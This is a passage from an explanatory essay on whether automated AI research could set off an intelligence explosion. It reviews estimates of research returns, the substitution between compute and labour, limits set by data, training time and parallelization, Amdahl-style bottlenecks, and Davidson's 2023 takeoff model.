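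*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a newer estimate of r, based on the efficiency of running models instead of training them. Software efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers at frontier companies about 2.4-fold, which puts r at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion, that AI systems become able to do new research tasks at a fast enough rate, and finds that recent progress probably meets it.

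Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain numbers, and 49 per cent of them met both conditions. That share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. The pace of efficiency progress affects the result most, and published estimates of it differ about tenfold. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

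### A value of λ that is too high

The λ of 1.40 in the 17-month example looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, as though each new researcher made the others more productive. Ord and Tadepalli both give 1 as the maximum in the standard theory, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic.

If λ is capped at 1 while β stays at 1.01, r is 0.99, just below the threshold for acceleration. Software would keep improving at almost today's pace, with each doubling taking slightly longer than the last.

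But this correction is not quite fair, because Ho and Whitfill estimated λ and β together. A steady trend gives the ratio between them but very little information about either one separately. If they had capped λ at 1, their estimate of β would probably have been lower too. With r kept at 1.39 and λ at 1, β would be 0.72. Each doubling would then take 82 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17.

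The high λ does not refute the case for acceleration, but the speed in the example depends on two numbers whose effects are hard to separate in the data.

### Growing computing power

All the historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so it is hard to know how much progress researchers would have made without that growth. Some ideas, such as the transformer in Chan and colleagues' example, bring large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in computing power may have made new easy ideas available. If so, those ideas would run out with a fixed stock of chips, and β would be higher than the historical record suggests.

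Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI show how much this could matter. Each year between 2022 and 2025, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software grew about threefold. If staff are the only input, r is about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill think computing power should count for about two thirds of the research input, since it takes up about two thirds of the research budget. On that basis, inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, and r is about 0.96. If computing power for experiments then stopped growing, r would fall further.

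Better statistics on past progress probably can't separate the effect of more people from the effect of more chips, because both increased together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. A developer could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and see how many useful ideas each group comes up with.

### What counts as better software

The step from the growth equation to r assumed that doubling *A* doubles the research workforce. Whether it does depends on what *A* measures.

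If *A* measures how efficiently a model runs, the step is sound, because halving the compute needed to run a model lets the same chips run twice as many copies. However, Ho and Whitfill measured how efficiently developers can *train* a model of a given quality. A developer that learns to train twice as efficiently usually builds a more capable model, which gives it better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the value of these better researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

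Measuring running costs avoids that problem, but Ord points out that a model in which AI systems only become cheaper to run describes a labour explosion, with ever more researchers who are no cleverer than the first. Ho and Whitfill say that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly notes that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

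This could make the true r higher than the estimates. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, a gain in ability adds more to research than the standard equation implies. For the same reason, Ord treats the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more effective. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, and Ho and Whitfill note that r would then be lower if *A* measured intelligence itself.

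Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and in the software around a model. Eth and Davidson think that counting these could as much as double r, and that counting new abilities could double it again. These are guesses, and Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 depends heavily on them.

### An equation far outside its range

Economists have tested the growth equation on economies where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort would grow many times over within a year or two, and there is no historical case of such rapid growth to check the equation against.

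One known fault of the equation is that it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. If the number of researchers shot up, it would predict almost immediate, limitless progress. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make that progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a different equation, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra researchers can add. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that his equation adds another quantity, so past growth rates are no longer enough to tell whether the loop explodes. Nobody has a good estimate of that quantity yet.

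### Where the loop stands now

The condition that r must be above 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that can also apply while people still do part of it. They measure AI systems by their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With computing power and the number of researchers fixed, progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent.

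The paper uses reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, which it describes as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. That is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the gain has been rising. Cunningham and Whitfill, who both worked on the paper, write in a note published by METR (2026) that the least certain part of the loop is how much a more capable AI system speeds up the search for better algorithms. They found reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but none strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

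## Limits set by computing power, data and training time

In the example where AI progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months, the pace depends only on the amount of research labour and the difficulty of finding new ideas. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments, data for models to learn from, and time for training runs to finish. Adding millions of AI researchers would not in itself provide more chips or make training runs finish sooner.

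### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Developers spend most of their research computing power on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If adding AI researchers made its research workforce a thousand times larger without adding chips, each researcher would have at most a thousandth as much compute for experiments as before. The actual share would be even smaller, because the AI researchers would use some of the same chips to run.

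Researchers short of computing power could put more thought into each experiment by choosing better ideas, designing smaller tests and stopping failing runs early. If this works well enough, labour and computing power are *substitutes*, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If it doesn't, they are *complements*, like lorries and drivers, where hiring more drivers helps only until every lorry has one.

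Economists cover both possibilities with one formula, the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

*F* is research output, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, each scaled so that today's level is 1. *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will raise its computing power per researcher by σ per cent. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

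Suppose the stock of chips is fixed, so *K* stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to:

F = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L)

Ten times as many researchers then produce 1.8 times as much, and a million times as many produce just under twice as much. No number of researchers can more than double output, because 1/L never falls below zero. For any elasticity σ below 1, the cap on the increase is a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At an elasticity of five sixths (about 0.83), the exponent is 5 and the cap is 32.

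Research output with a fixed stock of chips (today's output is 1):

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | no cap |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to examine the case against an explosion, with *F* as the pace of software progress. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy give caps from about 2 to 100. For American manufacturing, one estimate puts the elasticity at 0.7, which gives a cap of about 5. If AI research were like manufacturing, then without more chips, software could never improve more than about five times as fast as it does today, however clever the AI researchers were.

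Progress could also start to slow long before it came near the cap. With an elasticity of 0.83, a workforce a thousand times today's would make research about ten times faster. If software quality then doubled, the workforce would double again, but research output would rise by only 14 per cent. Meanwhile, new ideas would have become harder to find. In the 17-month example, β is about 1, so research output would have to double just to keep the growth rate steady. The pace of progress would therefore jump sharply when the AI researchers arrived, then decline.

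*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, r has to be above 1, which is the usual condition. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r has to be above 2. If it is below 1, an explosion can happen only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

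### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of computing power and how much of it the company used for research and for training.

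Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers during this period, so Whitfill and Wu could study how the companies responded. If wages double relative to the price of computing power and a company more than doubles its computing power per employee, the elasticity of substitution is above 1. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means computing power and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also made a second estimate to account for the possibility that experiments may have to grow as frontier models do, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. They replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train frontier models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable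 from zero. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The two answers differ because the price of a computation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power and a shrinking share on wages. Judged by the price of a computation, they seem to have been switching to the cheaper input, as companies do when one input can replace another. But frontier models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and a company that spends a growing share of its budget on something that keeps getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

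The disagreement persists when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024, start in 2020 or use only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, which is too generous in one case. When they calculate the price of computing power differently, the elasticity for raw computing power drops from 2.58 to 0.89. The margin of error includes 1, but taken at face value, 0.89 makes the inputs weak complements, with a cap of about 325 if they have equal weight.

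The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had only a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, although the two figures may define research differently. An error of the same factor for every company and year would matter little, but the results would be much less reliable if the true ratio changed over time. The near-frontier estimate would suffer most, because a constant ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments fixed, so the data cannot show how companies behave when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

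Both of them later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive. The best test would be a randomised experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill propose, but that is expensive. The paper suggests replacing some people in the experiment with AI agents. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling only one would help very little, researchers and computing power are probably complements.

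### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and Forethought argues that this undermines the whole objection. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If better software doubles both the number of researchers and the number of experiments, output doubles in the formula at any elasticity. The cap then disappears, and the outcome again depends on whether r is above 1.

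This reply fails if the experiments have to be near-frontier. More efficient training also improves the frontier model, so experiments have to be more ambitious to stay near the frontier, and a company can run only as many of them as before.

Forethought answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. Growth rates collected by Cunningham and colleagues fit this claim. The computing power of training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which fewer experiments would have slowed progress no matter how many researchers joined the field. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity such as 0.7, because the number of researchers was also rising quickly.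 The leading companies may also have acquired a growing share of the world's chips.

Developers might not need near-frontier experiments if they can extrapolate from small ones. A company that can predict the result of a full-size run from a test a thousandth of the size can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size run. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion occurs. Researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as frontier models grow, so that their tests could be an ever smaller fraction of the size of a full run.

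Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and could look for better ways to do so. But they warn that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A developer that tested only small models would have underrated many of the best ideas.

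Forethought has other reasons to distrust elasticities from manufacturing. Economists estimated them from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, but in an intelligence explosion it would change by many orders of magnitude. Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find ways of working that make better use of plentiful resources. AIs doing research might make such changes in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. In an informal survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one.

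Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity for AI research is between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite limited computing power, software advances alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. These figures are tentative and come from what Forethought calls a rough research note. Forethought also suggests that where the elasticity falls within this range makes little difference early in an explosion, but a workforce a thousand times larger would speed up research about tenfold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

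Other forecasts leave out shortages of computing power for experiments or training. In Tadepalli's simulations, about half of the draws led to an explosion, but "compute" means only the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli says explicitly that the model does not cover these shortages.

The number of chips would keep growing during an acceleration, doubling about every seven months at a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. It would grow about 36-fold over an acceleration that took three years, but only by about a third over one that took three months. A shortage of computing power for experiments is therefore most likely to limit the fastest scenarios.

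### When internet text runs out

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples that experts wrote for them. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may not be able to fill the gap, because they would struggle to write useful examples for a system that does the work better than they do.

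In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, developers increasingly let models learn from their own attempts. The supply of training data then depends less on what people have written and more on how many attempts the developer can run, so more computing power can partly relieve a shortage of data.

The same method suits much of AI research, where many results are quick to check. Biology is harder because researchers may have to grow cells or treat animals to test a proposal, which takes longer, costs more and gives noisier results. Chan and colleagues say the key question is how widely learning from automatic checks can be applied.

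Ord suggests that performance may level off in fields without a clean way to score answers. Training data also lacks much of what people know but can't easily put into words, as well as knowledge specific to a particular setting. A very intelligent system could remain poor at some skills because developers had no way to train them.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems rapidly get better at improving algorithms but not at most economically important work. The loop could continue because it depends only on the abilities used in AI research.

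AI research also includes work that is hard to check. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with people in the field. In five of them, participants named the quality or quantity of data as a limit on building systems that could contribute meaningfully to research. Two participants thought that AI systems could easily produce many ideas and that the difficulty was telling the good ones from the bad. Developers can't use automatic checks to train this kind of judgement until they have a reliable way to grade it.

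Better algorithms can reduce the amount of data a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress has had this effect, so data need not become a bottleneck. Whether this would prevent a bottleneck depends on how quickly the need for data falls compared with how quickly models grow.

### Why the length of the loop matters

A developer has to build a better system before using it, but the growth equation treats software as improving continuously, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Chan and colleagues say the most important delay is probably training runs, which can take three months or more.

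Ord compares the loop to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short to notice, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but it may be badly wrong about steps of several months.

The ninth doubling in the 17-month example takes about two weeks. If each turn of the loop took three months, software would have to become about 90 times better per turn to keep up that pace. Doubling that fast therefore requires either much faster turns or very large gains from each one.

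Gains that grow with every turn can still produce very fast progress. Suppose that software quality *A* starts at 1 and that each turn raises it by *A*². It then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth turn, about 3.3 million. In exponential growth, *A* would increase by the same factor each turn, but here the factor rises from 2 to 3, 7, 43 and 1,807. If each turn takes three months, the five turns take fifteen months.

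Even so, *A* is finite on every date, because each turn adds a finite amount and only four turns fit into a year. Its curve therefore has no *vertical asymptote*, a date by which *A* would pass every finite level. In the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with time measured in three-month units, *A* goes to infinity at three months, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

In the standard equation used in economic models of an intelligence explosion, any growth that is faster than exponential has a vertical asymptote. Ord's analysis distinguishes faster-than-exponential growth from growth with an asymptote. For example, monthly growth could rise from 10 per cent to 20 to 30, and keep rising by the same amount every month, without ever leading to an asymptote, though many readers of those models would conclude from the first three figures that one lay ahead.

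### Ord's singularity theorem

Ord calls a vertical asymptote a singularity and proves exactly when a step-by-step loop has one. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of the *n*th turn and Δ*A*ₙ the amount that the turn adds to *A*. There is a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- ΣTₙ converges, meaning that the generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many turns fit into a finite period.
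- ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞, meaning that the gains add up to more than any finite amount.

To meet the condition on time, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total is finite. If the generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total is infinite, and there is no singularity however large the improvement in each generation. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years. A gain of 1 per generation is then enough for a singularity, and so are shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because their total is also infinite.

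Very large gains per turn therefore can't make up for a loop that stays too slow. Ord concludes that a singularity depends mainly on shortening the loop, and much less on how much each turn achieves.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. As in Yudkowsky's later essay, AI systems speed up the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before:

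2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Both conditions hold because the doublings fit into four years and their gains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have no finite total. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and infinitely many more doublings follow in the last day and a half of the four years.

A model with a singularity, such as Solomonoff's, can describe a long period of rapid growth even if some limit later makes it fail. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite.

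### A minimum generation time

If no doubling can take less than 3 months, perhaps because a training run takes that long, Solomonoff's series still starts with doublings of 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later doubling also takes 3 months.

| Years since start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
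| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

Growth accelerates for almost four years and then settles at a constant exponential rate of four doublings, or sixteenfold, a year. At the initial rate, sixteenfold growth would have taken eight years.

The rate of growth also depends on how much each turn improves the systems. If every turn made them ten times better instead of twice as good, the same three-month minimum would allow 10,000-fold growth a year. If each turn added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear.

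Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely and describes how an explosion might then unfold. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time gets shorter and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as the systems approach some upper limit.

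AI progress might stop well before it reaches the greatest intelligence that is physically possible. It could stop at the best that neural networks can do on silicon chips, for example, or the best that the available training data allows. But a process with no singularity can still be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year.

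### Improvements without a new training run

Some loops are far shorter than three months. According to Ord, loops range from decades for developing the next way of printing chips, to months for improving pre-training, to seconds for redesigning the software around a model. Each turn of the outer loop in Weco's AIDE² experiment took about two hours, because the agent did not have to train a new model.

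Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. An agent can rewrite its own instructions repeatedly, but the underlying model limits what the instructions can achieve. Occasional slow steps may then determine how much the quick loops can improve the agent.

A developer can use post-training to improve the same base model repeatedly, using each improved version to work on the next. Chan and colleagues mention this as one way to avoid long training runs, but they say it is unclear how far it can go.

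A developer can also make pre-training faster. If efficiency doubles, a model that took three months to train could be matched in about six weeks. But the developer wants the next model to be better than the last, so it will probably use some of the gain to improve the model instead of finishing early. AI systems have already helped a little. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. Halving the time would take about 70 improvements of that size.

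Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs and other slow processes would limit an acceleration. The three-month minimum is therefore an illustration, and the real minimum could be much shorter if post-training can provide most of the gains that now come from new base models.

### How much research can happen at once

Even short experiments take time, and many depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this limits how many researchers can be useful at once. A company that doubles everything in a factory can make twice as many goods, but if it doubles its researchers, both halves might write the same paper, and the second copy would be worth almost nothing.

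Trammell's alternative to the standard growth equation includes this limit. In it, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or what he calls "parallelization technology", which divides up their work and combines the results. One example of this technology is software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

Trammell shows that no developer could have enough chips to avoid waiting by running every possible experiment at the same time. Even if each of the 10 trillion parameters (weights) in a model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross the structure needed to store them all. Researchers therefore have to learn from some experiments before they can choose the next ones.

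Some computations within a single experiment also have to wait for others. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each one.

Coordination is the other difficulty, but AI systems that do research have some advantages over people in coordinating. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI systems to think in more varied ways than a human team does.

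In *AIRA_2* (2026), extra GPUs improved a research agent's performance only when its parallel experiments shared their results. The agent runs many experiments at once and builds on the best results so far. When the developers ran the experiments without this sharing, performance soon levelled off, no higher than the agent could reach with one GPU.

The course of an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard analysis still holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

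In this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs. When r is higher, Trammell does not claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an explosion. To measure the limit's effect, he suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could then see the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination software.

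## Why a slow start can end in a fast final phase

AI systems can take over most of a research project without making it much faster, because the project still has to wait for people to do the rest. The pace rises steeply only when very little human work is left. Progress could also accelerate late for a separate reason, which still applies once AI does everything. If each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, most of the doublings come near the end. The two arguments depend on different facts, so they need separate tests.

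### The work left to people

Suppose a project with many tasks, all necessary, takes people 1,000 hours. AI takes over 500 hours of the work and does it 1,000 times faster, in thirty minutes. The rest still takes people 500 hours, so the project goes only about twice as fast.

If *f* is the share of the work that AI has automated and *s* is how many times faster than people AI does it, then:

speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

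The first term in the brackets is the time people still need, and the second is the time AI needs. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it can use many processors at once.

| Share automated | Speed if s = 1,000 | Hours for the project if s = 1,000 | Speed if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 1.8 |
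| 90% | 9.9 | 101 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 91 | 11 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

If AI does research tasks 1,000 times faster than people, more than nine tenths of the total gain in speed comes from automating the last 1 per cent of the work. If AI is only ten times faster, automating 90 per cent of the work already gives more than half of the final speed. The last few tasks left to people therefore hold research back severely only if AI is far faster than people at everything else.

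Automating the first half of the work saves about 500 hours on a project, while automating the last 1 per cent saves ten, so someone who wants to finish a single project gains most from the early automation. But the last 1 per cent matters for the pace of a whole field, where researchers start a new project as soon as they finish one. In 1,000 hours, they would complete 91 projects at 99 per cent automation and 1,000 at full automation.

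Research can speed up suddenly near the end even if automation advances at a steady pace. Suppose AI takes over ten percentage points of the work each year for ten years, and is 1,000 times faster at whatever it takes over. In the first five years, the field does about seven years' worth of research at the old pace. In the tenth year, it does about 46 years' worth, more than half of it in the last five weeks.

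### Weak links

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones came to a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), while trying to explain why two centuries of automation have not made economic growth explode. They start from William Baumol's "cost disease". Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy because their products become so cheap. Industries that improve slowly then make up a larger share, so growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

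Aghion and colleagues then apply this to research, where machines already do jobs such as sequencing genomes and solving equations. They treat the tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. In their main case, a temporary burst of automation gives research output a one-time boost but does not change the long-run growth rate.

If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Effective research effort grows exponentially, and technology improves at a steady rate that is higher than before. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, but growth doesn't explode unless AI automates every research task. With an elasticity of exactly 1, automating a large enough share of them could suffice.

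Under the formula, if AI halves the remaining human work every year, research speed goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Reaching 99 per cent automation takes almost seven years, and no single year stands out. If AI instead takes over ten percentage points of the work each year, research speed also doubles by the time half the work is automated, but the process ends with the extreme final year described above. An observer who knew only that AI had automated half the work and doubled research speed could not tell which path the field was on.

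Charles Jones, one of the three economists, has since developed the idea, which he calls weak links. His best-known illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes another. An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that large gains will come only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

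Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how little an economy gains if machines become infinitely productive at some of its work and nothing else changes. If that work accounts for a share *c* of all costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise total output by about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work people could do remotely at a computer, which they represent as half of everything paid to labour, or a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3, raise it by half if the elasticity is 0.5, and more than triple it if the elasticity is 0.75.

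These results are for the whole economy, which includes a lot of physical work. AI research is mostly done on computers, so AI could automate a much larger share of it. The elasticity between research tasks may also be different, and nobody has measured it well.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The other route to a late acceleration involves no human work. In the 17-month example, AI already does all the research, and each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

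| Doublings completed | Months since the start | Software quality | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 15.1 | 64 | 5 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 512 | 11 |

If the series went on forever, it would add up to just under 19 months, and half of that time passes before the third doubling is complete. At the halfway point the software is about six times as good as at the start, and less than eight months later it is 500 times as good.

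The early part of this series looks much like steady growth. The first two doublings take 7.9 months, compared with nine without acceleration. A difference of about a month would be hard to detect because researchers can measure software quality only roughly.

The doublings keep getting shorter only if *r*, the returns to research effort, stays above 1 and either AI does all the work or people's share of it shrinks fast enough. If people have to keep doing even 2 per cent of the work, research can never go more than 50 times as fast as it did without AI. Even if the workforce kept growing, its output would level off, and new ideas would still get harder to find.

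### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model that combines automation with these growth equations. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them.

The tasks cover the whole economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the tasks. The milestones therefore describe what AI could do, and actual use could come much later. Davidson chose 20 per cent somewhat arbitrarily. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5 per cent, while AI that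 could do 50 per cent might already be transforming the world.

The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) it takes to train the more capable AI. Open Philanthropy's full report gives a best guess of 10,000 times as much, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. Davidson based this figure on weak and conflicting evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest only about 100.

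As for speed, a simple estimate based only on rising human investment gave eight years. A more careful simulation that added some bottlenecks gave twelve. When Davidson let AI contribute to research and to the economy along the way, the estimate fell to five. He then ran the model many times with randomly chosen values for its uncertain inputs, and the median was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years.

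For tasks in AI research and chip design alone, the median was longer, at 4.3 years, because the measured period would start earlier. AI would probably reach 20 per cent of that work well before it reached 20 per cent of the economy.

Davidson treats bottlenecks less strictly than the formula does. If AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, he multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)³, depending on how much AI labour is available. Automating half the tasks therefore makes research between two and eight times faster. The upper limit exceeds 1/(1−x) because very good work on the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce human work on the others.

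Davidson's assumption about bottlenecks affects when the gains arrive. Suppose AI supplies 1,000 times today's labour on each automated task. Research would then go about 7 times faster at 50 per cent automation, 280 times at 90 per cent and 960 times at 99 per cent, so most of the acceleration would come well before the last 1 per cent. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the early stages then take slightly less time than they would without AI's help, and the late stages take much less.

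The model assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce this amount. It leaves out shortages of data and most delays in developing and deploying AI. It also assumes that capabilities improve smoothly, so its short transitions come from steep but continuous growth. When Davidson adjusted the results for some of these omissions, his own median estimate for the economy's transition was still about three years, but with a wider range.

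### What has happened since

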